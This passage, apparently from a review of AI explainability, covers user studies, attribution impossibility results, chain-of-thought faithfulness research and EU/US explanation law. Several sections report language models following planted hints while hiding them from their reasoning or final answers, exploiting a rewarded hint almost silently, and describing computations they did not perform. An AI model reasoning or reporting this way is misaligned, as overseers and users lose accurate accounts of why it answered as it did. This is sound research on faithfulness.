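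Participants compared the explanations on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured the written reasons. The averages were 1.31 for understandability and 1.33 for satisfaction. The understandability score was based partly on participants' ratings of whether the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The two scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.99 out of a maximum of 1), so the questionnaire barely separated understanding an explanation from being pleased with it. The study is good evidence that people prefer written reasons to scattered highlights, but it doesn't show that they learned anything true about the AI. It did not test whether participants could predict what either system would do.

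### An experiment with explanations of known correctness

Researchers can avoid the problem of judging faithfulness by inventing the model's rule themselves, because they then know exactly how wrong each explanation is. Baer and colleagues did this in an experiment with 200 people who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

Participants saw curves of 200 points and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. Each curve wandered up and down at random, with a 30-point peak or valley added somewhere. An added peak meant A and an added valley meant B. The random part produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation to know which one determined the label, and subject knowledge could not help them.

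The explanation was a heat map, a coloured band over part of the curve. In the fully correct version, the band covered the stretch that decided the label. In the other versions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that stretch. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. Even a correct heat map showed people only where to look, and they had to work out for themselves that the shape there mattered.

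Each participant saw heat maps of only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would score 50 per cent on average. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Described the right pattern |
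|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with heat maps that were 70 per cent correct than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower with heat maps that were 55 per cent correct. Both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy did not fall significantly between 70 and 55 per cent correctness, and the researchers could rule out a fall of ten points or more. However, accuracy at 70 per cent was already so close to guessing that it had little room to fall.

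The result at 85 per cent is inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with correct heat maps, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues conclude that there is probably a threshold between 70 and 100 per cent, but they can't say where.

The averages don't show how much participants differed. With correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, while many others scored near chance. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. So errors in the explanation seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

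Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without being able to put the pattern into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe.

A partly wrong heat map may also make it harder for people to apply a rule they know. With correct heat maps, 12 of the 14 people who described the right pattern got at least 16 cases right. With heat maps that were 85 per cent correct, only 8 of 17 did. These groups are small, and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as describing the right pattern even if the person didn't fully understand the rule.

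Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With correct heat maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40 per cent at 70 per cent correctness and 37 per cent at 55 per cent correctness, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Participants' ratings of the explanations had a weak to moderate correlation with their accuracy when the heat maps were correct, but most correlations were close to zero when they weren't.

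The experiment has several limits. Every participant saw some kind of heat map, so it can't show whether the less correct ones distracted people or just failed to help them. The simulated AI followed one simple rule and was always right. Every error in the heat maps was a band shifted to one side, whereas a real method's errors might be scattered across the input. The percentages measure overlap with the correct region, so a lender can't treat 85 per cent here as equivalent to a surrogate that matches its model's predictions for 85 per cent of applicants. Baer and colleagues also say it is unclear where current methods would fall on their scale.

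Still, this is better evidence than earlier studies provided. Baer and colleagues cite three experiments in which wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, recognising architectural styles or solving logic puzzles with an AI's help. Those experiments compared correct explanations with clearly wrong ones and measured task performance, which could have suffered because people trusted the AI too much or too little.

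### Accurate explanations that mislead

The people in that experiment often failed to learn the rule. An explanation can also mislead people who read it correctly. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed this with 41 law students, who had to decide whether they would trust a model that advised judges on bail. An earlier survey had found that students thought such a model should not use race or gender, and should consider whether the defendant had been in jail or had missed a court date. The researchers' model used race and gender and ignored the other two facts.

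Each student saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of its overall behaviour. All three explanations matched the model's predictions on almost every defendant in the test data.

| What the student saw | Match with the model's predictions | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| the model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| explanation using race, gender, past jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
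| explanation using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| explanation using past jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is very large. The students had also been warned that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. Their written reasons suggest they mainly looked for race and gender, which was sensible. They trusted the model because the explanation left out the facts that would have made them distrust it.

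Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with a perfect fidelity score. If two inputs always have the same value, the model can use one and the explanation the other, and their predictions will still match on every case in the data. Rudin thinks ProPublica was mistaken to conclude that COMPAS used race, because its scores could depend instead on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In both cases, changing one input at a time would show which ones the model uses.

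Students who could ask further questions were harder to mislead. In a follow-up, six students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model afterwards. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that people should be able to choose what they ask about.

An honest developer could produce a misleading explanation by accident if the method picked the wrong one of two correlated inputs. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies showing that dishonest providers can also make explanations hide a model's bias.

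### What an attribution can't guarantee

Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations were rules for the whole model. Feature attributions for single cases have a different weakness, for which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, give a mathematical proof. It applies to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
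- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's weight depends only on its own effect.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up how fast the output changes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

These properties don't ensure that a positive weight means what most readers would expect. Suppose two lenders score applicants only by how many credit cards they hold, and each number from one to five is equally common.

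| Number of cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender's score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second lender's score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An applicant with three cards scores 0.5 with either lender, 0.1 above the average. With only one input, completeness means its weight must equal that difference, so SHAP gives "number of cards" a weight of +0.1 in both cases. Another card would raise her score with the first lender and lower it with the second, but she can't tell from the weight which lender she is dealing with.

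The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone sees only an input's weight and has to say whether the output rises or falls when that input increases slightly. However they interpret the weight, their chances of being right in the worst case satisfy

P(say "rises" when it rises) + P(say "falls" when it falls) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of interpreting the weight is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that combines any given weight with any given behaviour near the case, which they do by adjusting the model's outputs for cases further away. The same argument applies to whether the output depends on the input at all, so a weight of zero doesn't mean that an input makes no difference. They cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that entry criteria with weights close to zero made no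 difference.

The theorem applies only to families of models flexible enough to include the ones constructed in the proof, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't cover the loan model, whose inputs are yes/no facts, or a simple weighted sum, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also describes the worst case, so attribution methods might work better on real models than on the ones in the proof.

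Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five data tables and three image sets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although the networks were small by current standards.

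Their remedy is to decide what the user needs to know and then run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For ten inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

Later work has found limits in simpler models and for other kinds of explanation. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated. As a partial solution, it gives weights to groups of inputs instead of single ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that equally good models can rank inputs in opposite orders when those inputs carry nearly the same information, so retraining a model may reverse an explanation that was faithful to it.

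Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether a faithful explanation reveals anything new about the model. They start with all the models that would give the observed output and discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining models, as a group, are less able to fit random data than the original set. By this definition, SHAP and anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. SHAP and anchors become informative if the trees are shallow, and counterfactuals do if the function can't change too abruptly. A developer can also make some explanations informative by guaranteeing that they hold throughout a region around the case.

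Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current explanations of single cases are meaningless. That is too strong for someone in Carla's position. If the lender tells her that it would have approved her with an income of 40,000, she learns something true and useful, even if she learns little about the rest of the model. The claim is more convincing for an auditor, who has to draw conclusions about people whose cases nobody has explained.

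### A minimum or a trade-off

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation must reach a minimum level of fidelity before its clarity matters, or whether fidelity can be traded for clarity. The Harvard group's definition implies a minimum, since it excludes false accounts. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that before interpretability can be used to evaluate models, claims about how a model works must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

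LIME looks for the explanation with the lowest sum of complexity and mismatch with the model. If length is penalized rather than capped, a large enough gain in brevity can outweigh a loss of faithfulness. Naveed and colleagues go further and say that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an AI's output.

The heat-map experiment supports the claim that faithfulness isn't sufficient, because more than half of the people given fully correct explanations failed to predict the AI well. The claim that faithfulness isn't necessary has weaker support. The written reasons may have helped people judge whether a review was fake, but that is different from understanding the system that classified it. In the heat-map experiment, where only the system's rule could help, people given the less faithful explanations performed close to chance.

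However, Baer and colleagues kept the heat maps in that experiment equally easy to read, so they could not test whether a simple explanation with some errors would teach people more than a correct but difficult one. Regulators also can't demand perfect fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone who looks hard enough will find inputs for which it is wrong. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

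A minimum is the better reading, provided it applies to the claims a reader will rely on rather than to an average score. The bail explanations scored 97 to 99 per cent and still misled students about what they most wanted to know. LIME's two-fact version of the loan model gets every score wrong by 0.05, which is harmless to an applicant who wants to know whether she would be approved. A letter that is right about Ana's missed payment but adds a false reason fails this standard, because she would act on both. The lender could leave out the size of the bonus for having both the income and a clean record, because she does not need it for her next application.

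## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, at whatever length the reader wants. The explanation seems interpretable from the start because nobody has to set a limit K, translate a database label or teach the reader what a weight is. But it isn't guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer, so a reader may understand every sentence without learning anything true about the model.

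Researchers study three kinds of explanatory text. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. A justification written after the answer can't have affected it, though it may still describe the reasons correctly. In a narrative of feature attributions, a method such as SHAP calculates how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction, and a separate language model turns those numbers into prose.

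### Large gains for model judges, small ones for people

Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied the first two kinds in January 2026. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers. Hong and Roth then changed each question in seven ways. For three of these, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3 write a new version. The other four followed rules:

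- Replace a key word with a related one: "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?"
- Change a word of quantity: "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- Add a fact: "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"
- Replace an assumption: a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin becomes one about a president, on the supposition that France has no king.

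Two language models acted as judges and predicted the explained model's answer to each changed question, first without its explanation and then with it. The table shows the average increase in the share of correct predictions.

| Judge | Chain of thought | Justification after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| weaker model | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| stronger model | 0.149 | 0.156 |

Reasoning written before the answer was no more useful than a justification written afterwards. The stronger judge gained less, partly because it predicted better without help. On questions with an added fact, for instance, it started at 0.627 and the weaker judge at 0.405. The weaker judge could score below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing because judges were allowed to decline to guess, so some of its gain may come from answering more often.

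Accuracy improved much less for people. When 28 volunteers did the same task with GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and model judges, but a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. The judges' gains are also poor evidence of how much explanations help people, because the judges' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time, and random yes/no guesses would match half the time.

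The volunteers' comments suggest why some explanations helped more than others. Volunteers predicted the model's answer to a changed question well when the explanation stated a criterion that also settled that question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

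GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old models by 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It uses 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age, and five language models as predictors. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The paper also expresses the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

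normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The models in the study scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that a self-explanation contains some information about the model that wrote it.

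But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Fluent prose can lose useful information

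In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth produced the attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. They put the results into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them.

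The table gives the average gain in exactly correct predictions across the three models, calculated from the published results.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| chain of thought | 21.5 |
| most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| sentence and its most influential words, in a template | 8.6 |
| justification after the answer | 3.5 |
| attributions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
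| most influential words alone, in a template | −0.3 |

Rewriting the evidence made it more fluent but much less useful. A whole sentence helped far more than isolated words, although both counted as one item.

Unlike in January, a chain of thought helped much more than a justification written after the answer. Much of its advantage seems to come from facts about the passage. One chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for the eastern office. A reader could use that fact to predict any competent model's answer. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the average gain was 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself.

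### A placebo for explanatory prose

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) examined narratives of SHAP values. A model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values behind each forecast into at most 200 words of prose. Narratives produced the same way in an earlier study had scored 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for quality. In the new study's five experiments, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgments, and no people took part.

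One experiment included a placebo, a narrative written about a different week. The judges estimated the size of the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Text shown | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| narrative for this week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| narrative for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Confidence rose significantly with the right narrative, while the rise with the wrong one narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference in confidence between the two narratives was not significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised the judges' confidence whatever its content. The results are consistent with this, but the borderline result for the wrong narrative makes it less certain than their summary suggests.

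The placebo result is also weaker evidence about understanding than it seems, because someone may know exactly why a model forecast 150 kilowatt-hours without knowing how far off the forecast was. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing understanding, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs and asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Accuracy was 53.3 per cent without the narrative and 57.9 per cent with it. The difference was again not significant, although the study could have missed a modest benefit.

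The judges always had the SHAP values, so the experiments measured only what prose adds to them. They didn't test how much prose helps a reader who can't use the values. Lukassen and colleagues expect people to do even worse than the model judges because fluent text may sway them more. But people who can't use the values might gain more from prose than GPT-4o does, and only a study with people could settle this.

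The clearest result was that narratives made the judges worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. The researchers altered past consumption so that winter weeks looked unusually low and summer weeks unusually high, then asked the judges whether the resulting forecasts were reliable. The judges caught 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts without a narrative and 15 per cent with one. With narratives, they also approved slightly more of the forecasts based on unaltered data, so the narratives seem to have made them more willing to accept any forecast. The narratives described the weights of the altered forecasts but made implausible inputs sound normal.

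### How often reasoning text leaves out the reason

A chain of thought helps produce the model's answer, so it might seem safer to rely on than a narrative written by another model. Researchers test whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the hint appears in the reasoning. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably a cause.

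Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives some of the newest figures of this kind. He tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 multiple-choice questions, with six types of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. A model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, so about three in ten left it out. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the hint:

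| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|
| the model had supposedly chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| the question's metadata includes this answer | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which accepted any reasoning with a telltale phrase as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to three model judges, gave 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion. The reasoning evidently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer.

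People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn that a hint changed it. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, though brevity may also explain why final answers omit the hint.

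Young's figures are higher than those he cites from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who measured 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and measured 74.8 per cent, so his higher figures don't show that models have become more open. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Chen and colleagues also trained models in a setting that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

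Hint tests have other weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Young ran each question once with each hint and once without, so some of the switches may not have been due to the hint. Better models may also stop following hints, leaving researchers few cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes that Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful.

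Researchers have also found gaps between the text and the computation without using hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning in which a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. The paper also cites research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route inside the model estimates the sum from remembered patterns for numbers of about that size, while others calculate it. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

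For reasoning text to be faithful, Barez and colleagues require its steps to affect the answer and to include all the important causes, but not to describe every internal operation. To check how often researchers assume that reasoning is faithful, they used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent, the method or safety argument relied on this assumption. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40 per cent.

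### Whether readers can follow the reasoning

Even if every sentence in a chain of thought affected what came next, a reader might not see how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B about school arithmetic problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next step again. If the step's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the missing sentence.

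Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, 50 times each. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Nobody scored above 48 per cent, and people who took longer did no better. At least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 questions, but that choice was right on only 40 per cent of those.

One item shows why the task was so hard. The step to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model began the next step differently. A more natural guess is the earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint. Changing one sentence doesn't necessarily change the final answer, so the experiment is good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence leads to the next, but weaker evidence that they misjudge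 why the model reached its answer.

### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions of 2016 and 2017 and the prediction test give different verdicts on some of these texts.

| Text | Qualitative understanding (2016) | Three questions (2017) | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning that omits the professor's opinion | clear, but fails local fidelity | fails | depends on the test cases |
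| SHAP weights in prose | passes if the weights are faithful | answers the first question at most | no significant gain |
| reasoning full of facts about a passage | clear, fidelity unknown | no evidence that it answers them | large gain |
| carrying the one in 36 + 59 | passes | passes | correct predictions, but no gain |

Fluent prose easily meets the 2016 definition's conditions about the reader, so only the local fidelity condition can exclude false explanations. LIME can check local fidelity because its surrogate produces an output for every variant of a case. A paragraph produces no outputs, so someone has to read it and work out what it implies for each variant, which turns the fidelity check into a prediction test. The formal test of 2017 has the same difficulty because it requires a rule that anyone can run on a changed case.

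The three questions from 2017 are easier to apply to a written paragraph. In Young's experiment, the professor's opinion was a main factor in the answer, removing it would have changed the answer, and it explains why the same question got two different answers. Reasoning that omits the opinion therefore fails on all three questions, even if the rest sounds sensible. A SHAP narrative can list the main factors, but readers can't tell from a weight what would happen if an input changed.

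Leaving out the professor's opinion may not lower an explanation's score on the prediction test if every test question keeps the professor's remark. But if the professor favours B instead of C, a reader who trusted the written derivation will still predict C and be wrong. An explanation can also score well for the wrong reason, as when it contains facts about a passage that help readers predict several models' answers equally well.

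The account of carrying the one is acceptable under all three approaches. It correctly implies that replacing 59 with 58 lowers the sum by one, though anyone who can add could have predicted that without an explanation. Only someone who wants to know the model's internal steps has grounds to reject it. Barez and colleagues want to know those steps, but they classify explanations with omissions of this kind as incomplete rather than false, and as potentially useful once someone has validated them.

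They recommend that researchers keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but test them before calling a model interpretable. Part of this testing is simple for a single decision. If a language model refused Carla's loan and gave her income as the reason, the lender could run her application again with a higher income. The lender would also have to remove anything else in the file that might have influenced the model, such as a loan officer's opinion, because the model's explanation might not mention it.

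## What the law now accepts as an intelligible explanation

The Harvard working group claimed in 2017 that a legally required explanation must show whether and how certain factors affected a decision. The group based this claim on US rules written for human decision-makers. Courts and legislators have since had to decide what people can demand when a machine scores them. Their answers mostly support the claim, but European law also requires clarity, which the group did not define.

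### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The most detailed ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her not creditworthy.

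Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone significantly affected by a fully automated decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to withhold anything beyond what CK already had.

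The company had sent CK only a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic facts equal weight. She could not tell whether a fact such as her address had helped or hurt her. The score also showed very good credit standing, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false. If it was, CK had received a real-life version of the false letter to Ana, which was easy to read but wrong about the decision.

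In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The company sent CK nothing more, yet the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she already had enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had processed for each factor in the score
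- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. With all this information she could probably have recalculated her score by hand, which is close to what Lipton means by simulating a model. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information the GDPR required the company to give her.

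### Why a formula was not enough

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words for "useful", and the Romanian version uses one for "relevant". The English and German words can mean either that people can understand the information or that it is worth having. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be both understandable and worth having. It also applied Article 12, which requires information to be concise, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language. Finally, it considered that people need the information to contest a fully automated decision under Article 22, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

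The Court concluded that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

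This reasoning is about what a reader can understand, so it might still allow a formula as short as the loan model's. But Carla would also need to know that the lender approves loans at 0.6 or more, and an applicant who doesn't read formulas would need a different explanation.

As an alternative, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept, for a credit profile like CK's, an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the working group's second question, which asks whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. The lender could tell Carla that it would have approved her with an income of 40,000. The Court's wording isn't limited to one change at a time, so the lender could also tell Ben that he needed both the income and a clean record.

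However, the Court permits this kind of explanation but doesn't require it, and doesn't specify which changes a company must report. A lender could truthfully tell Ben that more time in his job would have made no difference, and he still wouldn't know how to get the loan. Ben could object that such a letter gives him no basis for contesting the decision, which the right is meant to let him do.

The judgment also touches on the third question, why similar cases get different results. If Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a favourable score but given the operator an unfavourable score for CK, it would have to explain the difference. Both scores would be for the same person, though, and the Court did not say that Carla could demand to know why her neighbour got a loan.

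The suggestion about changed data is also relevant to the dispute over internal steps, because nobody has to examine a model's internals to give such an explanation. The Court refers to explaining how the "mechanism" functions, which could mean more than this, but it clearly doesn't expect CK to study a full trace.

### The trade-secret objection

Dun & Bradstreet's objection has some merit even for short explanations. Suppose the lender tells Carla that her score is 0.4, and that it would have been 0.9 with a higher income or 0.2 with a missed payment. She then knows three of the loan model's four possible scores. Ana's letter would supply the fourth, 0.5, so the two of them could reconstruct the whole model. A single letter would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of inputs.

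Austrian law went much further than this concern justified. As a rule, it denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide in advance how to balance the competing interests in every case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might. Trade secrets can therefore limit an explanation, but the Court repeated that they should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

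This largely agrees with the working group, which argued that companies could explain decisions without giving up their secrets. It also partly addresses the problem of checking an explanation. CK can't tell from a clear letter whether it is true, but an authority that has the formula could run her data again and compare the results. The judgment provides for this disclosure only when a company claims the information is protected, though the GDPR separately lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work.

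### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is least certain when a person takes part in the decision. A loan officer who reads a model's score and then makes up her own mind has arguably not made a decision "based solely" on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers such cases (current text published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk).

A person can use Article 86 if all of these conditions hold:

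- An organisation made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 excludes one category on it, critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

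The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The working group's questions don't cover the system's role. If Carla's loan officer saw a score of 0.4 and refused her, Carla could ask whether the officer had followed the score or had other reasons.

The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 is vaguer. It probably includes the main factors, but the article doesn't mention the effect of changing them. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Court's reading of "meaningful" in the GDPR supports that view, although the GDPR is a different law.

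Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will therefore probably remain secondary to the GDPR, and it covers only high-risk systems.

Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the AI Act. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), with which the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July, delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. In the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the draft amendments, officials explained that until the classification rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The final text postpones the same rules, so by the same reasoning Article 86 takes practical effect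 on 2 December 2027.

The amended Act covers systems in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems stay the same. A private lender that keeps its 2026 model unchanged may therefore never owe Carla an explanation under Article 86. She could still rely on the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

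### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is narrower but older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit or closes an account must give the customer the specific, principal reasons for its decision. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

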